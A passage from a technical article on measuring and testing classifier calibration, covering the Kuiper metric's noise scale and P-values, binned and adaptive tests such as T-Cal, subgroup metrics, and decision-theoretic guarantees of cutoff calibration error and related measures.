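A perfectly calibrated classifier has a Kuiper metric of 0 in the population, but its value in a sample is almost always higher because outcomes vary by chance. Interpreting a value such as 0.025 therefore requires knowing how large a value chance alone would produce with the same confidences. For the Kuiper metric, this can be calculated using the theory of random walks.

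### The running total as a random walk

Suppose that a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its outcomes are independent of each other. A prediction with confidence s has outcome 1 with probability s, which raises the running total of outcome minus confidence by 1 − s. It has outcome 0 with probability 1 − s, which lowers the total by s. The expected change is

s(1 − s) − (1 − s)s = 0

At a confidence of 0.8, for example, the running total rises by 0.2 four times out of five and falls by 0.8 one time out of five. It is therefore a random walk without drift, meaning that it has no tendency to rise or fall.

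Each step has variance s(1 − s), and the variances of independent steps add up. Since the cumulative differences are the running total divided by n, the last one has standard deviation

σ = √(Σ s_i(1 − s_i)) / n

The noise scale is √(Σ s(1 − s))/n, where s is the confidence of each prediction and n is the number of predictions. Because s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, the noise scale is never more than 1/(2√n), which is about 0.016 for 1,000 predictions. It doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can compute it before checking any answers. For the running example's three confidence methods, it is 0.0155 for Method A, 0.0138 for B and 0.0132 for C. Method B's Kuiper metric of 0.025 is therefore 1.8 times its noise scale, and Method C's 0.06 is 4.5 times its own.

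Answers with a confidence of 100% add nothing to the noise scale, because a perfectly calibrated model would get all of them right. If a model gives all of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 100% and one is wrong, the Kuiper metric is 0.001 but the noise scale is 0. The model is certainly not perfectly calibrated, although its calibration error is tiny.

The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose someone samples ten answers to each of 100 questions, and the ten answers to a question always have the same confidence and are all right or all wrong. The data then contain 100 independent outcomes instead of 1,000. The true noise is √10 (about 3.2) times what the formula gives, so chance variation would look like miscalibration.

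### From the noise scale to a P-value

The cumulative differences of a calibrated classifier form a random walk. When the walk has many small steps, dividing it by the noise scale gives approximately standard Brownian motion, a continuous random process that starts at 0 and has a standard deviation of 1 at the end. After the same division, the Kuiper metric therefore behaves like the range of Brownian motion, which averages 2√(2/π), about 1.60, and the KS metric behaves like the greatest distance of Brownian motion from 0, which averages √(π/2), about 1.25. With Method B's noise scale and many distinct confidences, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average Kuiper metric of 0.022, almost as high as Method B's 0.025.

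The P-value is the probability that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get a value at least as large by chance. Tygert derives it from formulas that mathematicians published in the early 1950s. With x for the Kuiper metric divided by the noise scale,

P = 1 − Σ (8/x² + 8/((2k − 1)²π²)) · exp(−(2k − 1)²π²/(2x²)), summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

The series converges so fast that its first term is enough for any x up to 2. A similar series gives the P-value for the KS metric.

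| Metric divided by noise scale | P-value, Kuiper | P-value, KS |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3.0 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

At the usual 5% level, the Kuiper metric is therefore significant from about 2.5 noise scales.

These P-values are exact only in the limit of many predictions. Tygert tested them on simulated, perfectly calibrated data sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 predictions, with 100,000 data sets of each size. The P-values were slightly too large, especially at 100 predictions, so the test raises false alarms less often than its nominal rate.

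The P-values are also too large when a model uses only a few distinct confidences and the analyst merges ties. Method B's running total then has only four points after the start, so it has few chances to reach an extreme. A random walk with four equal steps has an average range of 1.1 noise scales, compared with 1.6 for a walk with many small steps. The series gives Method B a P-value of 0.28. Counting only the ten intervals that four groups can form gives a P-value between 0.07 and 0.20, which is still not significant.

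### The size of an error and the evidence for it

The Kuiper metric measures the size of the miscalibration, but its ratio to the noise scale measures the strength of the evidence that there is any. Tygert simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier and one whose errors were all in the same direction, at three sample sizes:

| Predictions | Calibrated: Kuiper metric | Calibrated: in noise scales | Miscalibrated: Kuiper metric | Miscalibrated: in noise scales |
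|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.035 | 1.0 | 0.189 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 1.6 | 0.191 | 16.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 | 1.2 | 0.178 | 48.8 |

For the calibrated classifier, the metric shrinks as the sample grows, but the ratio shows no trend. For the miscalibrated one, the metric stays near 0.18 while the ratio grows roughly with the square root of the sample size.

A large sample can therefore make a small error overwhelmingly significant. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues found this with ResNet18 on the ImageNet training images. The Kuiper metric was 0.033, or 111.7 noise scales, over all 1,281,167 images, and 0.117, or 10.2 noise scales, on the 1,300 images of wild boar. The error on wild boar was more than three times as large, but the evidence of miscalibration was far stronger on the full set because it has about 1,000 times as many images. The metric ranged from 5.2 to 8.3 noise scales for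 the other four classes in the paper, so the miscalibration was highly significant for all five.

A poor result for a single class doesn't show that a classifier is miscalibrated overall. Each class contains only the images that truly show one kind of object, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier need not be calibrated on such a subset. For example, a classifier that can't tell two equally common kinds of snake apart, and always names the same one with confidence 0.5, is calibrated over both kinds together. But it is right on every image of the snake it names and wrong on every image of the other, so its Kuiper metric is 0.5 for each.

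The noise scale also determines how much data a test needs. If all errors are in one direction, the population Kuiper metric equals the average gap. If s(1 − s) averages 0.19, as it does for Method B, an average gap g equals 2.5 noise scales when n is about 1.19/g². This means about 480 predictions for a gap of 0.05, 3,000 for 0.02 and 12,000 for 0.01. At these sizes, the test detects the error a little more than half the time, so a reliable test needs about twice as many predictions.

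### What happens as the sample grows

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that the Kuiper and KS metrics distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated classifiers if the sample is large enough. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, both metrics tend to 0 as the sample size n grows, assuming that outcomes are independent, confidences are distinct and no single prediction keeps a fixed share of the total variance. For a miscalibrated classifier, the expected values of both metrics stay above some positive number, assuming that the calibration curve stays the same as n grows and the distribution of confidences converges to a fixed one.

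Binned ECE behaves differently if the bins become narrower but the number of predictions per bin stays bounded. It then keeps a noise floor even under perfect calibration, as described earlier. The theorem for miscalibrated classifiers is less obvious. If every bin holds ν predictions and each bin counts by its width, the expected squared estimate approaches the average, over the whole confidence scale, of

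(r − s)² + r(1 − r)/ν

where r is the true frequency at confidence s. With ν = 16 and s = 0.9, this is 0.0056 for a calibrated classifier, with r = 0.9. It is also 0.0056 if r is 0.953, because outcomes that are closer to certain are less noisy, and the reduction in noise exactly offsets the real gap. A classifier with such gaps over most of the scale would have the same expected estimate as a calibrated one, however large the sample.

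The paper's simulation used nine perfectly calibrated data sets and nine miscalibrated ones at each sample size, with 16 predictions in each bin, and averaged the results. Binned ECE was about the same for both kinds of data and did not improve with more predictions. As the number of predictions grew, the Kuiper metric fell rapidly towards 0 for the calibrated data and stayed level for the miscalibrated data. When divided by the noise scale, it stayed near 1.6 for the calibrated data and grew steeply for the miscalibrated data.

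But the simulation keeps 16 predictions per bin at every sample size, so more data only create more bins. With 32,768 predictions it uses 2,048 bins, whereas the square-root rule would give 181. For a calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidences, the earlier formula K/(6n) puts the noise in the squared estimate at 0.010 with 2,048 bins and 0.0009 with 181. If the number of bins and the number of predictions per bin both grow, the noise and the cancellation within bins disappear for any smooth calibration curve, and binned ECE approaches the population ECE.

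Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that binned ECE works if the number of predictions per bin grows without limit. They conclude that it needs "infinitely denser" observations than the cumulative metrics. That is correct in this sense, but it doesn't imply that a binned test needs more data to detect a particular error. They also write that the cumulative metrics have no "explicit" trade-off between noise and resolution, but Method B shows that there is an implicit one.

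### What the Kuiper metric detects and what it misses

A standard test with bins is the chi-square test. It divides each bin's squared gap by the variance that chance would cause, and adds up the results:

χ² = Σ n_b (y_b − c_b)² / (c_b(1 − c_b))

Under perfect calibration, each bin adds about 1 to the total on average. With four bins, the total exceeds 9.5 only 5% of the time. Method B's total is 62, which chance would produce about once in a trillion samples, but its Kuiper metric isn't significant.

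The next table also shows how many answers each test would need for these gaps to reach the 5% threshold.

| Method | Kuiper metric in noise scales | Answers needed, Kuiper | Four-bin chi-square | Answers needed, chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.8 | 1,900 | 62 | 150 |
| C | 4.5 | 300 | 36 | 260 |

The Kuiper and chi-square tests need similar amounts of data for Method C, whose errors all have the same sign, but the Kuiper test needs about 12 times as many answers for Method B. If an ECE of 0.1 came from errors in one direction, the Kuiper test would need only about 120 answers. Method B's errors alternate in sign across four stretches, so its Kuiper metric is a quarter of its ECE and the test needs 4², or 16, times as many answers. With m equal alternating stretches, the required sample is m² times as large.

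The chi-square test did so well on Method B because its bins matched the four groups. With two equal-count bins, the errors cancel and χ² is 0. Using too many bins can also hide errors. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers slightly different confidences, all close to 0.75, and 80% of the answers are right. The average gap of 0.05 is 3.7 noise scales, so the Kuiper metric has a P-value of about 0.001. With 50 bins, χ² would average about 56, below the 5% threshold of 67.5, so the chi-square test would usually miss the error. With four bins, χ² would average about 17 and the test would usually detect the error. The Kuiper test needs no bins and works well when errors keep the same sign over a wide range of confidence, but a test with suitable bins is much better when errors alternate in sign.

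### A binned test that adapts to the curve

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, worked out how many bins a test should use. For a yes/no event, their statistic is

T = Σ (n_b / n) · [ (y_b − c_b)² − (1/n_b²) Σ (y_i − f_i)² ]

where the inner sum runs over the predictions in bin b. The subtracted term removes the noise. What remains in the brackets is the sum of the products of the errors of all pairs of different predictions in the bin, divided by n_b². This is close to the idea behind rankECE, which multiplies only the errors of neighbouring predictions. Under perfect calibration, the errors are independent and average zero, so the expected value of T is 0 for any number of bins. For Method B with four bins, T is 0.0092, about 16 times its standard deviation under perfect calibration.

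Lee and colleagues construct a miscalibrated classifier for which the statistic, if the noise isn't subtracted, is lower on average than for a perfectly calibrated one. As in the example with 16 predictions per bin, less noisy outcomes hide a real gap.

The best number of bins depends on how smooth the miscalibration is, as measured by a parameter a. If a = 1, the gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal can't change faster than some constant times the change in confidence. Higher values mean a smoother curve. For a yes/no event, T-Cal uses about n^(2/(4a + 1)) bins. With a = 1, that is 15 bins for 1,000 predictions and 39 for 10,000. With a = 2, it is 4 and 7. The smallest ECE that the test can reliably detect is proportional to

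n^(−2a/(4a + 1))

When a = 1, halving the detectable error takes about 5.7 times as much data. The authors also prove that no test can improve on this rate for all curves of the same smoothness.

A test for one simple error, such as the same gap at every predicted probability, needs only four times as much data to halve the detectable error, and the Kuiper test achieves that rate. T-Cal's rate is slower because its guarantee covers every curve of the given smoothness, including curves whose gap alternates in sign. Testing full calibration with many classes takes far more data. With ten classes and a = 1, halving the detectable error takes about 90 times as much data.

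The smoothness of a real calibration curve is unknown, so an adaptive version of T-Cal runs tests with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects perfect calibration if any of them is significant. It keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests, which raises the smallest detectable error only slightly. The proofs also assume that the confidences are spread over the whole scale without large clusters or empty stretches, which isn't true when a language model writes its confidences as round numbers. For classifiers with a finite set of confidences, the T-Cal paper instead uses a separate binomial test for each value.

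No sample size guarantees that a test will detect miscalibration unless we assume something about how smooth the calibration curve is. Lee and colleagues prove that if the curve only has to be continuous, then for every test with a 5% false alarm rate and every sample size, there are classifiers with an ECE of at least 0.1 that the test misses about 95% of the time. The Kuiper metric provably detects any miscalibrated classifier given enough data, but the amount it needs depends on the curve.

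The impossibility result in the T-Cal paper applies to every test, including one based on the Kuiper metric, and T-Cal is itself a binned test with the best possible rate for smooth calibration curves. Guy and colleagues therefore misread the paper when they cite it as proof that binned methods inevitably fail basic requirements for power or consistency.

Lee and colleagues simulated calibration curves with many alternating bumps, using samples of up to 10,000 predictions. T-Cal missed the miscalibration least often. A test based on ECE with a fixed number of bins failed when the bumps were narrower than the bins. A classic test that fits an S-shaped curve to the outcomes also failed, and more data didn't help either test. The comparison somewhat favoured T-Cal, because its number of bins was set using the true smoothness of the calibration curve.

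The simulations didn't include the Kuiper metric, but its noise scale indicates how it would have performed. With 10,000 evenly spread confidences, the noise scale is 0.0041, so the threshold is about 0.010. If the curve has 20 equal alternating bumps, the Kuiper metric is a twentieth of the ECE, so the ECE would have to be about 0.2 to reach the threshold. If the bumps cover the middle half of the scale, as in the paper, a T-Cal test with 40 bins matched to the bumps would reach its threshold at an ECE of about 0.012.

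T-Cal's adaptive test was also applied to real image classifiers, and its results didn't always follow binned ECE. The confidences of a network called MobileNet-v2 were recalibrated in several ways, and each version was tested on 8,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The test rejected a version with an ECE of 0.0169 and accepted one with 0.0176. Sample size also mattered. On 40,000 ImageNet images, the test rejected a version of another network with an ECE of only 0.0063. Acceptance means only that the data contain no significant evidence of miscalibration. Since no trained model is perfectly calibrated, the T-Cal paper also describes a test for whether the error exceeds a small tolerance, which shrinks as the sample grows.

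### Comparing groups of different sizes

Unequal group sizes cause the same confusion between chance and error within a single data set. A group with 1% of the data and a typical mix of confidences has a noise scale ten times that of the whole, so its Kuiper metric is likely to be larger even if its calibration is just as good. The subgroup metric of Guy and colleagues, described earlier, corrects for this. In symbols, it is

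M = largest value of D_k · σ_0/σ_k over all groups k

D_k and σ_k are the Kuiper metric and the noise scale of group k, and group 0 is the whole data set. A Kuiper metric of 0.2 in a group with 1% of the data counts as 0.02. The factor is 1 for the whole data set, so M is never smaller than the ordinary Kuiper metric.

M was tested on two public data sets. One is a 2019 census survey of 134,094 Californian households, in which a model predicted whether a household has a tablet computer. The other, from the 1998 KDD Cup data-mining competition, covers 80,796 people who had received donation requests from a veterans' organization, and the model predicted who counted as a "star donor". A program formed up to 1,000 subgroups of at least 10 members by repeatedly splitting the data at the median of a randomly chosen attribute. A quarter of the data was held back for testing, and the metrics were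 computed before and after isotonic regression.

The table also shows the largest Kuiper metric of any group before the noise adjustment, and the average value that chance would produce in that group under perfect calibration.

| Data | Kuiper metric, all data | M | Largest without adjustment | Average from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, before | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| California, after | 0.0037 | 0.017 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
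| KDD Cup, before | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| KDD Cup, after | 0.0066 | 0.015 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Isotonic regression lowered the Kuiper metric by a factor of about 14 in both data sets and also lowered M, but the unadjusted maximum rose in both. It was 1.7 to 2.9 times the average expected from chance. The largest of about 1,000 values would typically be about 2.3 times that average even if all the groups were perfectly calibrated and independent, so the unadjusted maximum mostly reflects noise in the smallest groups.

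M is also a maximum over many groups, so its threshold must be higher than 2.5 noise scales. In a smaller study of 10,680 households in Orange County, M was 4.5 noise scales after isotonic regression. The P-value would be about 0.00003 for a single group chosen in advance, but it could be up to 1,000 times higher, about 0.03, for the largest value among 1,000 groups. This is still some evidence of miscalibration in a subgroup, even though the Kuiper metric for the whole county was slightly below the average expected from chance.

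Guy and colleagues note that M mostly reflects the whole population when overall calibration is poor, and responds to smaller groups only once the overall error is small. The California results fit this pattern. M equals the ordinary Kuiper metric before isotonic regression and is nearly five times as large afterwards. The adjustment is suited to finding the error with the strongest evidence, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which group gets worse probabilities. If s(1 − s) averages 0.19 and all confidences are too high by 0.05, the error is 11.5 noise scales in a group of 10,000 people and 1.1 in a group of 100, although both groups get equally bad probabilities. Without the adjustment, a perfectly calibrated group of 100 would have an average Kuiper metric of 0.07, and would look worse than a group of 10,000 with a real error of 0.05.

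## What each metric guarantees to a decision-maker

The tests in the previous section show whether an error could be due to chance, but not how much it harms someone who acts on the confidences. Rossellini and colleagues therefore want a calibration metric to be both testable and actionable. A metric is testable if an analyst can estimate it reliably from a finite sample, and actionable if a small value limits the harm to people who treat the confidences as true probabilities. These demands conflict because the metrics with the broadest guarantees are the hardest to estimate.

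### What miscalibration costs

Suppose a user has to accept or reject each of a model's answers. Accepting a wrong answer gives a loss of t, and rejecting a right one gives a loss of 1 − t, for some t between 0 and 1. With t = 0.9, accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. If a fraction q of the answers at some confidence are right, the average loss is t(1 − q) from accepting them and (1 − t)q from rejecting them. The second loss minus the first is q − t, so the user should accept when q is above t. The user doesn't know q, so the natural rule is to accept when the confidence is at least t.

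This rule leads to a wrong decision only if t lies between the confidence and q. A wrong decision adds a loss of |q − t| per answer, which is at most the gap between q and the confidence, so the average loss from wrong decisions over all answers is at most ECE. The avoidable loss is the difference between the user's loss and the loss after the best possible remapping, a rule that replaces each confidence with another number before the user decides. Rossellini and colleagues prove that ECE bounds the avoidable loss for every t and, under mild conditions, for every bounded proper scoring rule, because such rules are mixtures of these accept-or-reject decisions.

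The avoidable loss is often much smaller than ECE. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, describe a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% has no avoidable loss, because correcting the forecasts would not change any decision. The avoidable loss is largest, at 0.1, for thresholds such as t = 0.4.

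Hu and Wu define the calibration decision loss as the largest avoidable loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, including decisions with many possible actions. They prove that

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 · ECE

The factor of 2 arises because payoffs between 0 and 1 allow a wrong decision to lose as much as 1, while the losses t and 1 − t are only 0.5 each at t = 0.5. The lower bound matters when a classifier uses many different confidences. Suppose it uses 100 equally common confidences from 0.01 to 1, and each is off by 0.1. ECE is 0.1, but at any one threshold these errors change decisions only for confidences within about 0.1 of it, so the avoidable loss in an accept-or-reject decision is at most 0.01.

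### Cutoff calibration error

Like ECE, the calibration decision loss can't be tested without assumptions about the calibration curve. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* points out that, if no confidence repeats, someone who already knows the outcomes can replace each confidence with its outcome, so even a perfect forecaster can appear to have a large avoidable loss, however large the sample.

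Rossellini and colleagues solve this by limiting the remappings. Their metric, cutoff calibration error, is

largest | E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}] | over all intervals I

where 1{f(X) in I} is 1 if the confidence is in the interval I and 0 otherwise. Replacing the expectation with a sample average gives the largest total miscalibration over any interval, which is the Kuiper metric. Equal confidences always belong to the same intervals, so the estimate is the version of the Kuiper metric that merges ties. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses a closely related quantity, step calibration error, which corresponds to the KS metric.

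The guarantee for cutoff calibration error covers monotone remappings, which either preserve or reverse the order of the confidences. A remapping that preserves the order only moves the user's cut-off t, for example from 0.5 to 0.6. This changes only the decisions with confidences in the interval between the two cut-offs. If the cut-off moves up, the user rejects these answers and gains t − Y on each. Their confidences are at least t, so the total gain is at most the total of f(X) − Y, which, averaged over all answers, is at most the cutoff calibration error. The same argument works if the cut-off moves down. A remapping that reverses the order can change decisions in two intervals, one on each side of t, so the general bound on the loss that a monotone remapping could avoid is twice the cutoff calibration error.

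*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two benefits of perfect calibration, "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that users' average loss is what the confidences led them to expect, and "no regrets" means that no remapping of the confidences would have reduced that loss. The table gives the surprise and the regret for the 1,000 answers in the running example. The surprise is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the expected and actual numbers of right answers above the cut-off, divided by 1,000. The regret is the largest avoidable loss over all values of t.

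| Method | ECE | Kuiper metric | Largest surprise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

For Method C, any single threshold leads to wrong decisions in at most one of the four groups, so the largest regret is 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, much less than the largest surprise. The Kuiper metric ranks Methods B and C in order of surprise, while ECE ranks them in order of regret. Both metrics give only upper limits on regret, so a lower value doesn't prove that a method leads to better decisions. Method A is uninformative but has no surprise or regret, because these guarantees cover only the harm from miscalibration.

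### Distance from calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran proposed a different metric in 2023. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would make the confidences perfectly calibrated:

distance = smallest E| g(X) − f(X) | over all perfectly calibrated classifiers g

The smallest average change in confidence that makes Method C calibrated is 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from every confidence achieves this, and no smaller average change can lower its average confidence from 0.66 to its accuracy of 0.60.

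Their motive was that ECE can jump when the confidences hardly change. Suppose a model gets 750 of 1,000 answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, which is perfectly calibrated. Now lower the confidence of the 750 right answers to 0.749 and raise that of the 250 wrong ones to 0.751. The distance is at most 0.001, because no confidence has moved further than that. But the answers at 0.749 are now all right and those at 0.751 are all wrong, so

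ECE = 0.75 × 0.251 + 0.25 × 0.751 = 0.376

or slightly more than 3/8. Błasiok and colleagues consider such a jump a defect of ECE, but Rossellini and colleagues use the same example to argue that the jump is a useful warning. A user with t = 0.75 now rejects every right answer and accepts every wrong one, at an average cost of 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 3/8. Reversing the confidences would reduce the cost to 0.

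Before the confidences changed by 0.001, the user accepted every answer and lost 3/16 per answer. The change doubled that loss. The cutoff calibration error detects this. The right answers form an interval whose total miscalibration is 0.75 × 0.251 = 0.18825, and twice this value is 0.3765, just above the avoidable loss of 0.375.

The example is contrived because the answers with slightly higher confidence are all wrong and those with slightly lower confidence are all right. If the same tiny changes in confidence were random, about 75% of the answers would be right at each confidence, and ECE would be only about 0.001.

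### One family of metrics

ECE, cutoff calibration error and a close relative of the distance all have the form

largest E[ w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ] over all allowed weighting functions w

A weighting function assigns a number to each confidence, and the metrics differ only in which functions they allow. Smooth calibration error, which is related to the distance from calibration, allows only weights between −1 and 1 that change no faster than the confidence.

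| Metric | Allowed weights | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Any value from −1 to 1 at each confidence | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 1 or −1 on one interval, 0 elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.06 |
| Smooth calibration error | From −1 to 1, changing no faster than the confidence | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Method C's errors all have the same sign, so a constant weight of −1 is best for all three metrics. For Method B, ECE's weights can be 1, −1, 1 and −1, matching the alternating errors. The smooth weights at confidences 0.3 and 0.5 can differ by at most 0.2, as can those at 0.7 and 0.9, and each group's total gap is 0.025. The smooth calibration error is therefore 0.025 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.01. In the example with 0.749 and 0.751, the weights can differ by only 0.002, so the smooth calibration error barely detects the reversal.

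Smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance from calibration and at least an eighth of its square, as Rossellini and colleagues note, citing Błasiok and colleagues. Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced a practical alternative, SmoothECE, in 2024. It has no bin edges because it blurs neighbouring confidences, much like adding a little random noise to each one before computing ECE. In the example, noise of 0.05 would make 0.749 and 0.751 practically indistinguishable, and the error would fall from 0.376 to roughly the size of the noise.

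Rossellini and colleagues connect the three main metrics in a chain:

distance²/9 ≤ cutoff calibration error ≤ ECE

The right-hand inequality is the earlier result that the Kuiper metric never exceeds ECE in the population. For the left-hand one, suppose the cutoff calibration error is 0.01. Dividing the scale into ten equal intervals and replacing each confidence with the true frequency in its interval makes the classifier perfectly calibrated. The miscalibration of the ten intervals adds at most 10 × 0.01 to the average change in confidence, and the width of the intervals adds at most 0.1, so the distance is at most 0.2. A small distance does not guarantee a small cutoff calibration error. In the earlier example, the distance was at most 0.001 while the cutoff calibration error was 0.188.

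A classifier with widely separated confidences can't behave like the example. If its distinct confidences are all at least b apart, ECE is at most 1 + 1/b times the distance. For Method B, with b = 0.2, the factor is 6. For a model that reports whole percentages, the factor is 101, which is too large to be useful.

Rossellini and colleagues also compared the metrics in a simulation in which nobody reversed anything on purpose. Each case had a number x, evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the true frequency was

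a(1 − 2x)² + (1 − a)x

In one simulation, the true probability of the outcome followed a rising line when a = 0 and a U-shaped curve when a = 1. A logistic regression, which can only produce an S-shaped curve, was fitted to 500 cases and used to make decisions at a threshold of t = 0.35. Across 100 random values of a, low ECE and low cutoff calibration error were associated with low avoidable loss. The distance from calibration, approximated by smooth calibration error, had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with avoidable loss.

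*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* reports estimates from 1,000 cases in the same set-up. At a = 1, the smooth calibration error was 0.025 on average, the cutoff calibration error 0.136, and binned ECE with ten equal-width bins 0.064. The U-shaped curve is symmetric, so the fitted confidences are all close to the curve's average, 1/3. The true ECE is therefore about 0.26. Binned ECE is much lower because nearly all the confidences fall into a few bins, where the errors cancel.

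### How much data the guarantees need

For any distribution of the data, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the estimated cutoff calibration error from n independent cases differs from the true value by at most

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and a probability of 95%, this margin is 0.22, which exceeds even the 0.188 in the example of the reversed confidences. It is also far larger than typical sampling error. The noise scale for 10,000 predictions is at most 0.005, so a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average Kuiper metric of about 0.008 or less. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 5 million cases. The bound is mainly of theoretical interest, as it shows that the error shrinks at a known rate for every calibration curve, which is impossible for ECE. The distance can also be estimated with an error that shrinks in proportion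 to 1/√n.

The same margin appears in a procedure for guaranteeing a low cutoff calibration error. The analyst trains a classifier on half the data and computes its Kuiper metric on the other half. If the metric plus the margin is within a chosen tolerance, the analyst keeps the classifier. Otherwise, the analyst forecasts the overall frequency for every case. With 10,000 cases, 5,000 are used for testing and the margin is 0.32. For any tolerance below 0.32, the procedure returns the constant forecast, however good the classifier is.

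Isotonic regression has a guarantee without this fallback. Whatever the calibration curve, the cutoff calibration error of the recalibrated confidences is at most 0.35 with probability 95% for 10,000 cases, and this limit falls towards 0 as the number of cases grows. An isotonic fit gives each block of cases their average outcome, so the Kuiper metric is exactly 0 on the data used for the fit, and an analyst needs to compute it on fresh data. Gopalan and colleagues extend Brümmer and du Preez's result on isotonic regression from regular proper scoring rules to all bounded ones.

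Platt scaling has no such guarantee, since its S-shaped curve may not fit the true frequencies. Rossellini and colleagues construct an example with four equally common confidences, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, in which the distance from calibration stays above 0 even with unlimited data. By the chain of inequalities, the cutoff calibration error and ECE stay above 0 too. They suggest checking the Kuiper metric after Platt scaling and using the constant forecast if the metric exceeds a tolerance, but almost any fit would pass at their proposed tolerance of 0.22 for 10,000 cases.

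### Are monotone remappings enough?

Rossellini and colleagues also use the umbrella argument described earlier to explain why they consider the best possible remapping an unrealistic standard. When confidences are continuous, that remapping can be extremely jagged, and the usual recalibration methods, isotonic regression and Platt scaling, consider only monotone remappings.

Gopalan and colleagues give a theoretical basis for considering only order-preserving remappings. They prove that, apart from constant factors, the loss these remappings could avoid lies between the square of the cutoff calibration error and the error itself. A low error is therefore sufficient for low avoidable loss and, to some extent, necessary. They also show that if one allows every remapping that changes no faster than the confidence, no finite sample is enough to test the avoidable loss, because a smooth function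 can cross a threshold any number of times by oscillating slightly around it. The loss remains testable for a class somewhat broader than monotone remappings, those that lead the user to accept answers in up to r separate intervals of confidence, and the data needed grow roughly in proportion to r.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* counters that restricting the remappings amounts to an assumption about the classifier's errors that users can't easily check. The paper overstates the problem when it says that monotone remappings capture only a general upward or downward bias and not systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. For example, moving 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 corrects an underconfident forecaster and preserves the order.

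However, when errors alternate in sign, the Kuiper metric can be much smaller than the loss a user could avoid by remapping the scores. The earlier model with 20 groups and alternating errors of 0.2 has a Kuiper metric of 0.01. At t = 0.5, the best monotone remapping reduces the user's loss by only 0.01 per answer, but the best remapping of any kind reduces it by 0.0825, more than eight times the Kuiper metric. The ECE, 0.20, is an upper bound on this reduction.

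The paper's own construction is less extreme. Most cases have confidence 0 and never have outcome 1. The rest are spread evenly over m confidences between 1/3 and 2/3, which are alternately too high and too low by 1/3. If m is 10 and each of these confidences covers 0.3% of the cases, the cutoff calibration error is 0.001 and ECE is 0.01. A perfect correction would lower the Brier score by 0.0033. The paper proves that no fixed way of using the confidences can prevent losses of this kind. For any very small cutoff calibration error c, some forecaster with that error causes an avoidable loss of at least a constant times c^(2/3), which is much larger than c.

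As mentioned earlier, the paper found that cutoff calibration error doesn't always rise and fall with the avoidable loss. This result comes from repeating the logistic-regression simulation with each confidence f replaced by 1 − f. The paper attributes it to the best remapping no longer being monotone. But reversing the confidences turns a rising remapping into a falling one, and the bound of Rossellini and colleagues covers both. The experiment therefore shows that the bound can be loose. The alternating errors are an example of what the bound doesn't cover.

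The paper instead proposes changing how people use the confidences. If users round each confidence to a multiple of 1/m before deciding, binned ECE with matching bins limits their regret for every decision. The paper's new metric, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds each confidence randomly up or down and chooses m to balance the rounding error against the measured loss. Users who round the same way have regret of at most four times this metric. Halving its estimation error takes slightly more than four times as much data, compared with eight times for binned ECE or SmoothECE.

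Rounding weakens the guarantee in another way, because regret is then measured only against users who could change their decisions based on the rounded confidences. In the example with 20 groups, rounding to tenths hides the alternating pattern, so the regret becomes small even though the user still makes the same poor decisions about many answers.

Chatterjee and Barber state that rankECE is testable and actionable, but its guarantee can't cover every remapping of every classifier. When a classifier's calibration curve jumps between 0 and 1 without any pattern, rankECE is near 0, even though a perfect remapping would remove the whole loss.

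An analyst may not need to choose between these positions when a language model states its confidence as a number. Such models use so few different values that, with enough answers, each value can have its own bin. ECE is then testable, and its guarantee covers every remapping, including those that treat 41% and 42% differently.

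## Whether a forecaster can game the metric

A calibration metric can also influence the confidences that forecasters report. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can get a lower measured error by reporting different ones, choosing forecasters by that metric rewards inaccurate reports.

### What truthfulness requires

Suppose a forecaster knows the true probabilities of a list of events with independent outcomes. A calibration measure is truthful if, whatever those probabilities are, the forecaster minimizes the expected measured error by reporting them. This extends the idea of a proper scoring rule from a single prediction to a measure computed on a whole sample.

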